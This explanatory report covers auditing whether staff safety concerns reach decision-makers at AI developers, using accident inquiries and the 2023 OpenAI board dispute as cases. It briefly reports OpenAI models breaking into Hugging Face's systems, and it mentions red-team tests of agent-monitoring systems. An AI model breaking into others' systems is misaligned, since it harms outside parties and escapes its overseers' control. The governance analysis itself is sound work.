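# Auditing Whether Staff Safety Concerns Reach Decision-Makers at AI Developers

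## What an escalation path is and what an audit of it must establish

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test each model for dangerous abilities and faults before releasing it. The researchers and engineers who run those tests usually see a problem first, but few of them can do much about it, because only a handful of executives and directors have the power to delay a release or stop a training run. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model, product or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law or company policy. An escalation path is the sequence of people and steps by which such a concern moves from the person who raises it to someone with the authority to delay, change or stop the activity in question.

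Auditors of an escalation path gather evidence of how it works and compare that evidence with stated requirements, called audit criteria. Some criteria come from law, some from general standards, and others from the developer's own publications, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents the company's organisational processes for assessing and reducing severe risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations among the main instruments for making AI developers more transparent. An audit of an escalation path draws on both, since it checks whether insiders' warnings reach decision-makers.

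### One concern, followed upwards

In a hypothetical case, an engineer is reviewing a test of whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks, ten days before its planned release. The model succeeded in 120 of 1,000 attempts, or 12%. The developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, requires extra safeguards at 20%. The engineer notices that the test software cut off 300 of the attempts for length and counted them all as failures. If those attempts had been allowed to finish, the success rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 42%, so nobody knows whether the model reaches the 20% threshold.

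The engineer tells a manager. The manager can assign someone to repair the test but cannot move the release date, so the concern goes to the safety group, which writes the risk assessment and can recommend a delay. Only an executive can order a delay, and only the board can overturn that decision.

Developers divide this authority differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety framework, Mowshowitz identifies veto points over big advances in capability, held by senior executives, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation retains control over safety decisions, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight falls short. An auditor therefore has to find out who uses the authority as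 well as who holds it on paper.

On the first day, the engineer uses ordinary discussion, such as a remark at a desk or a message in a team chat, which leaves little trace and which nobody has to answer. Formal reporting goes through a reporting channel, which is any route the developer has designated for concerns. It should also leave an entry in the case log, the developer's record of the concerns it received, with dates, handlers and outcomes. External whistleblowing takes the matter outside the company, such as to a government agency.

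It can be hard to tell discussing a concern from reporting it, because a manager is often a designated channel. OpenAI lists managers as a channel alongside HR, Compliance and Legal, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires them to escalate issues promptly through the appropriate pathway. At a company with such a rule, the engineer's chat with the manager may already count as a report, even if neither of them thinks of it that way or writes it down. OpenAI has also run an Integrity Line since April 2024 that takes anonymous reports at any hour, and its policy recognises the right of staff to go to agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

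### Four outcomes

The engineer's discovery can end in one of four ways.

- Never raised. The engineer assumes that somebody else has noticed, or does not want to be the person who held up the release, and says nothing.
- Raised and lost. The manager means to pass the matter on and forgets, or the safety group files it under routine repairs.
- Late or softened. The manager writes that scores "may be somewhat understated", the safety group shortens this to "minor software issue, fix scheduled", and the executive reads "testing complete, one open item". Or the full account reaches the executive the day after release.
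- Intact and overruled. With a week to go, the executive learns that the true figure lies anywhere between 12% and 42%, and releases the model anyway.

Only the first three are failures of the path. In the fourth, someone with authority to act had the facts in time and made a decision. That decision may be reckless or breach the safety framework, but a better path would not have changed it. The remedy is to change the rules that bind the executive or to have a more forceful board. An auditor who treats every rejected warning as a path failure ends up assessing the developer's appetite for risk, which is a separate job that needs different expertise.

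If a manager decides that the flaw is unimportant and drops it, the concern counts as lost rather than overruled, because the manager had no power over the release. When an executive claims to have considered a concern, an auditor should check what the executive read before accepting the claim, since it may have been only the soft phrase about an open item. An overruled engineer may also want to go to the board, so an audit of the path includes whether a route exists for that.

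A channel can receive every concern without getting any of them resolved. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed safeguards for a hypothetical US government programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Her design includes a dissent channel for technical staff, and she specifies that it should resolve concerns rather than merely take reports of them. A surrogate would represent the dissenter, who could then stay anonymous. In the engineer's case, this would mean more than issuing a case number. A named person would have to decide what to do about the 300 missing results and give reasons before the release date, though the decision could still go against the engineer.

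### The audit questions, in order

1. Does the path exist? The auditor looks for a route from the engineer's desk to a person who can delay the release, with a named post at each step and a way round any post-holder who is part of the problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) obliges the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but a channel is only the entrance to a path. Its scope matters too. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes Anthropic's published policy as one that addresses non-compliance with the company's safety framework. An honest mistake in a test fits awkwardly under that heading. When AIWI wrote, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy at all.

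2. Do staff know the path and trust it? If engineers cannot find the route or do not believe in it, they keep quiet, and in a case log their silence looks exactly like an absence of problems.

3. Does the path carry concerns intact and in time? Here the auditor sets the engineer's first message beside the paper that the executive read, and dates each handover against the release. Speed can improve a great deal when someone designs for it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, which cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

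4. Does anyone answer? The auditor looks for a decision, the reasons for it, and proof that the engineer received both. An entry that goes from "received" to "closed" with nothing in between is a lost concern with good paperwork.

5. Are reporters safe? Retaliation is adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern or helped someone else to do so. OpenAI promises in its policy to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and the dismissals at the company in October 2026 made the worth of such promises a live question.

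Asking the questions in this order keeps an auditor from reading too much into good figures. Closing cases quickly means little at a company where most engineers have never heard of the channel. The answer to the last question also affects the answer to the second, because colleagues watch what happens to the first person who speaks up and decide how far to trust the channel.

### Who could do the audit at the end of 2026

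A developer's internal audit team can read confidential case files and knows how the company runs in practice. But it works for the people whose conduct it examines, so a direct line to the board is close to essential. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would send reports of dangerous capabilities to internal audit as well as to leadership. If the developer follows that design, the team would be part of the escalation path and would be auditing its own handling of those reports.

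Outside firms are more independent of the developer, at least in principle. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with its safety duties (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for the work existed yet.

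Embedded assessors, the newest candidates, are independent evaluators who work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. The idea has a long history outside AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. In AI it dates from March 2026, when one member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

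The main reason for an escalation auditor to work on site is to attend meetings. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who does so can see how people make deployment and escalation decisions, and whether this differs from the written process. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations out of sight, and they list as a drawback for developers that employees may reveal concerns they have not raised with management. Those disclosures would be especially useful to an escalation auditor, because each is a direct example of a "never raised" concern.

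So far, assessors have looked at other things. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with AI agent monitoring, the security controls on agents, and model alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend). Their minimum includes checking whether people review and escalate alerts from monitoring software, but they cover how a company escalates issues and makes decisions more broadly only in an appendix of further applications.

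### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic supplied the six-member team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

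METR seems to be free to publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. When a committee of British MPs asked about redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

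OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, takes no payment, and may ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

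Transluce's terms include an escalation route for disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions. These go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can approach the Committee directly. The Committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

One clause in the OpenAI pilots would badly hamper an audit of escalation. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, it cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This is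 a minor problem for a study of model behaviour, since evaluators can often check the logs instead. But an auditor learns whether engineers trust a channel mainly by asking them, and the developer could withhold its attestation from the most damaging answers.

### Escalating what the evaluators find

An assessor who discovers something serious faces the same problem as the engineer, and Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to handle it. The lightest is to have no formal procedure, which appears to have been the case in METR's March pilot. Anthropic fixed one serious monitoring fault within 24 hours of METR finding it, but METR's public report describes no process for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

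Under a stronger arrangement, findings go to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the response. That person may have reasons to play down bad news, or may have too little influence with the board. Evaluators could therefore take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases send a largely unredacted report to a government agency.

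Charnock and colleagues recommend using the senior employee and board routes immediately. They treat the government route as a high-priority addition that may be hard to secure while developers host assessors voluntarily. They also want individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection against retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify which findings are serious enough to escalate to the next level. Without an agreed threshold, a developer and an assessor can argue about that throughout the release process. Timing is also a problem because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, evaluators may not learn that a developer has ignored a concern until their next visit unless the assessment is continuous. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, for example, could easily end before anyone on the Committee has replied.

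## How engineers' warnings were lost before four disasters

The most detailed accounts of warnings that failed to reach a decision-maker come from official accident inquiries. Investigators can take sworn testimony and read years of memos and emails, so they can often name the person who did not pass a warning on. Four cases from spaceflight, aviation and deep-sea diving include most of the failures that an auditor of an escalation path should look for.

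### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw its work. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA headquarters, were above those managers in the launch chain.

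The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers raised concerns about the cold in a teleconference with Marshall. The forecast for the morning was in the low 20s Fahrenheit. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning.

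Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

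Reinartz and Mulloy did not pass Thiokol's objections on to Aldrich. A colleague had advised Reinartz that evening to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz told the commission that he had decided against it. He and Mulloy called Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., but they talked about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of the objections. The launch director said that, had he known, he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53 degrees.

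Mulloy argued that the matter did not need to go above his level because Thiokol had resolved it and the launch broke no rule. The commission disagreed, finding that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

### Columbia, 2003

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia soon after launch on 16 January 2003. Columbia broke apart on its return sixteen days later, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had spotted the strike on film the day after launch. They could not see how bad the damage was, so NASA and contractor staff asked three times for military images of the wing in orbit.

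The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the route each request took. The first went from the head of the photo analysis group to a launch manager, and the second from a contractor's manager to NASA's head of shuttle integration. The third came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed it to his own engineering department, although requests during a flight usually went through the Mission Management Team.

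On the seventh day of the flight, the launch manager telephoned a Defense Department representative to request images, and the military began planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None could identify one, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes, according to the board's chronology, which Spaceflight Now reprinted.

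The engineers took this as a final answer to their own request. Ham later said she had not known about that request. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. He declined because he expected the same managers to refuse again unless he had definitive data.

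Besides the three requests, the board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers later said they had not heard the engineers' concerns, and the board attributed this partly to the managers' failure to ask or listen.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes less than five months apart killed 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

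Boeing employees had come close to identifying the fault years before. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds, and the company did not report the pilot's result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes both episodes. The chief project engineer, who had approved the system, told the committee's staff he had not known that it relied on a single sensor.

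Summarising the committee's conclusions, AirInsight (2020) wrote that Boeing had either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or dealt with them inadequately. But even a perfect escalation path cannot pass on a concern that most of the experts do not have. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), put some of the blame on the engineers' own faulty technical assumptions, alongside management's lack of transparency and the FAA's weak oversight.

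One warning did reach someone with the authority to act. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. Shareholders later sued over the board's oversight of safety, and a Delaware court allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

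An expert panel convened by the FAA examined Boeing's safety culture after the crashes and reported in February 2024, more than five years after the first one. It drew on more than 250 interviews. Boeing had a company-wide reporting channel called Speak Up by then, but the panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety, and interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would keep communication open and prevent retaliation. Managers could also still influence the pay and furlough ranking of the engineers who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf.

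### Titan, 2023

The Titan submersible imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the vessel and wrote a report of his safety concerns. He objected in particular that the company had not scanned the carbon-fibre hull for flaws. Rush met him to discuss the report, and OceanGate dismissed Lochridge soon afterwards.

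Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation claims from maritime workers. OceanGate sued him for disclosing confidential information. The two sides settled later that year, and he dropped his complaint before OSHA ruled on it.

The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its 2025 report that the deaths were preventable. It found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising concerns. The board also criticised OSHA for investigating slowly and coordinating poorly with the Coast Guard, which caused the government to miss an early chance to intervene.

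At OceanGate, Rush had the authority to stop the dives, and he heard the objection directly from the person who made it, five years before the implosion. An audit would count this as a concern that reached the decision-maker intact and that he overruled. The failures came afterward. OceanGate fired the objector, nobody independent could overrule Rush, and the complaint stalled at the outside agency.

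### The recurring mechanisms

NASA normally required contractors to show that they were ready to fly, but Lund testified that on the eve of the Challenger launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His engineers could not do so because every earlier flight with damaged O-rings had returned safely. Columbia's engineers had an even harder task because Ham's colleagues wanted a "mandatory" need for images, which only the images could have shown. An AI developer would reverse the burden of proof in the same way if it refused to rerun a test until the engineer with 300 missing test results proved that the model exceeded the 20% threshold.

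Doubts also get lost when managers shorten a document. In February 1985, after a cold launch had damaged several seals, Thiokol produced an 18-page analysis that included a warning about low temperatures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that by the top-level review nine days later, the analysis was down to one page, which described the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. The page also listed the second O-ring as a backup, although NASA had officially stopped treating it as reliable in 1982.

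The Columbia analysis lost its uncertainties in a similar way within about an hour, without anyone having to lie. On 24 January the engineers stressed those uncertainties to a packed room, and a manager then summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He did say there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this", but Ham restated his account as no safety issue, and the minutes omitted the foam strike.

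Informal requests and vague warnings are easy to disregard. When NASA's head of shuttle integration called a Defense Department office about images of Columbia, he stressed that he was only gathering information. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad and told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and the commission agreed that the statement was ambiguous. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had wanted the company to stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals. When investigators asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

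Sometimes a single manager also decides which concerns reach executives. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because a seal had failed, and then waived it himself for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy told the commission that his level dealt with many problems that never went higher. Some filtering is reasonable, since executives who receive every anomaly will struggle to notice the serious ones. But a manager's filtering mistakes go uncorrected unless somebody else can report what the manager holds back. NASA's safety staff might have done this for Columbia, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "present but passive", and the agency's most senior safety official deferred to the programme's managers over the images.

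The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers notice a departure from what the design should do, analyse it, and find a reason to accept it within some limit. A successful flight seems to confirm their reasoning, and they judge the next departure against the new limit instead of the original design.

The designers of the space shuttle's O-rings had not expected hot gas to touch them at all. By 1984 Marshall was accepting up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, but the shuttle kept flying. That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Marshall had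 requested this, and a Thiokol engineer said he recommended closure "Because I was asked to do it." The entry changed to "closed" five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules rather than knowingly broken them under pressure. If she was right, an auditor who checked only for compliance would have passed them. But NASA did require managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and a simple check of Mulloy's six waivers would have shown that this rule was broken.

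### The warnings that nobody investigates

Because an inquiry begins after a disaster, investigators can easily pick out the warnings that came true. At the time, those warnings were mixed in with many others. Seven shuttle flights had returned with heat damage to these seals before Challenger, so anyone who had predicted disaster each time would have been wrong seven times.

The managers on the Challenger call made a related mistake with their own data. They looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees, and saw no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found a clear link between damage and temperature. All four flights launched at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty launched at 66 or above. Studying only disasters likewise leaves out the cases that ended safely. To learn how dangerous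 it is to ignore warnings, a researcher would need to know how often organisations ignored them without harm, and what happened when organisations listened.

The inquiries incidentally recorded a few concerns about hazards that did not cause the accidents. Rockwell was worried about ice before the Challenger launch, but the commission ruled it out as a cause. During Columbia's last week, two engineers worried that the shuttle might land with flat tyres, and one ran simulations of it. Their concern never reached the Mission Management Team, but flat tyres did not destroy the shuttle. Even a correct warning might not have saved anyone. CBS News reported that the Columbia board's chairman told senators it was unclear whether the best spy satellites could have detected the damage.

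An auditor therefore cannot use the inquiries to estimate how likely a developer with a bad path is to have a disaster, but can use them to learn where paths fail. They are useful for this because the auditor can check for each kind of failure directly, without knowing whether the concern was right. If an engineer's analysis contains a serious doubt and the executive's summary omits it, the path has failed, even if the doubt later proves unfounded.

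| Mechanism | What the auditor examines | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed burden of proof | Replies to people who asked for a delay or more testing | Managers demand proof of danger that only the refused test could supply |
| Summary without the doubt | Each version of a finding, from first analysis to executive paper | Error ranges, missing data or dissent drop out |
| Informal request ignored | Chat messages, emails and meeting notes beside the case log | A clear request has no entry and no answer |
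| One manager as the only gate | Who can forward a concern when its first recipient will not | Nobody can, or nobody ever has |
| Normalised deviation | The original limit and every later exception to it | Limits loosen after each breach, with past success as the main reason |
| Retaliation | What happened to earlier objectors | They lose work, pay or standing soon after objecting |

Developers also have evidence that accident investigators lack, because they can see the concerns that no incident followed. An auditor who samples from all the concerns staff raised, not just those that preceded an incident, can estimate how often concerns are lost or softened before they reach decision-makers.

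## What reached the OpenAI board in 2023 and 2024

The closest thing to such an inquiry at an AI developer is a lawsuit. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him four days later. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial, in Oakland in spring 2026, produced sworn testimony about what the directors had known.

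Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo; and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two seats.

Musk's lawyers chose much of the testimony about the board. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about the charity's purpose and its money, so the verdict does little to show which witnesses were right about the board.

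### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner claimed on a podcast that the directors learned of the release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath and said she had seen screenshots there, according to courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley also said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch.

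Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account matches those of two directors without such ties, and the lack of communication seems well established.

It is less clear why the board wasn't told about ChatGPT in advance. Toner took the silence as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. But OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and an executive might sincerely have thought a preview too minor for the board. An auditor would look for a written rule on which releases directors must hear about in advance. If OpenAI had no such rule, its reporting process didn't ensure that directors heard about releases, but nobody broke a procedure by staying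 quiet.

### Safety approvals and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that reviewed potentially risky models before release. Toner alleged in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working (Fortune, 2024).

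According to one allegation, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of earlier press reports, includes this episode and another in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Altman allegedly did not tell the board about the test.

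Toner's testimony partly confirms the second story. According to Local News Matters (2026), she said she learned after GPT-4's release that Microsoft had put out a version without DSB approval. On this account, Microsoft skipped the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he failed to report it. How serious that was depends on when he found out.

Witnesses' accounts appear to conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, went through DSB review. Toner testified that it did not, and that Altman told the board it did not need to. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said of what appears to be the same model that Altman had told her the legal department thought it could skip the DSB. She asked Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, and concluded that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court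 that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). To be safe, she said, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

Two witnesses who accuse Altman of giving false information disagree about whether the review took place. Both could be right if the review came after the release, or if Toner knew only what Altman had told the directors. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever said he did not know.

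Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model proved safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that he was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyers presented them. If Murati is right that the review happened, Schizer's assumption that the model was released without one is wrong, but the alleged false statement is still at issue. Altman testified that he had not misled anyone at the company.

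### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Murati first complained to Altman himself, in a document dated 30 September 2022. She wrote that constant panic was generating "chaos and churn" and asked him to bring his concerns directly to her. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, described this document and the evidence Murati later passed to Sutskever, including screenshots of messages and allegations about Altman's previous job.

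Sutskever began talking to the independent directors in 2023, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. He then compiled a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section covered what Altman had said about Kwon and the DSB, and another alleged subtle retaliation against Murati for her feedback. Most of the material discussed in testimony, though, was about how Altman managed people.

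In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever explained why he sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He feared that Altman, the chief executive, would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Sutskever also worried about leaks, so he used a form of disappearing email. By then he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

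Sutskever's memo reached people with authority to act, and they acted on it after doing little to check it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or to the other people he named as witnesses, and he recalled no discussion among directors about doing so. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge, he called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He also said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

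Toner explained the haste by saying the directors believed Altman would do everything in his power to undermine them if he had any warning, Silicon UK reported. That is a difficulty when the subject of a complaint runs the company. It does not explain why nobody quietly called Kwon, although even one call might have alerted Altman.

The secrecy also left the directors with little evidence they could show anyone afterwards. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but after the dismissal she pressed them for a fuller justification, and she testified that their process could not be trusted. She was also the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave. Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Sutskever also changed sides. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk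 v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

### The reported letter about a research advance

Within a week of the dismissal, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters did not name its sources, and its reporters had not seen the letter. The discovery was reportedly connected to a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. The Verge then quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board had never received such a letter.

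Neither Toner nor Sutskever attributed the dismissal to a research breakthrough. Toner described a pattern of behaviour and said there had been no single cause. OpenAI's outside lawyers later concluded that the decision had not arisen from concerns about the pace of development. This makes it unlikely that a letter caused the dismissal. Researchers could still have sent one that the directors ignored or never saw, which would be more worrying for an audit of escalation.

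### The law firm's review and Altman's account

In December 2023 a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not the report.

WilmerHale's findings favour Altman in several respects. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the old board had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that the board removed him because of a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

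WilmerHale found that the old board's directors had acted within their broad discretion, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The firm also concluded that the November announcement had accurately recounted the board's reasons. This means that the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he lacked candour, but it does not establish whether they were right.

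Toner's complaints about safety information may be compatible with the finding that safety did not drive the decision. A director who believes a chief executive misreported a safety approval can call this a safety problem or a trust problem. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", although her main example was an attempt to skip a safety review. The published summary contains no finding on whether the DSB approved three enhancements or one, or on what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo.

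Transformer reported that when Toner repeated her allegations in May 2024, Taylor replied in a statement to TED, the organisation behind the podcast. He relied on WilmerHale's conclusion that safety concerns had not prompted the decision to remove Altman. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as going further at the trial, where he said that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor's experience is useful evidence about the period after November 2023, but he was not on the board during the disputed events.

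Altman cited misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, noting that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. Piedmont Exedra also reported his conditions for returning, which included a new board that "would work with me". This condition gives some reason to be cautious about a review that the new board commissioned. But Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the other new director.

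### The Safety and Security Committee

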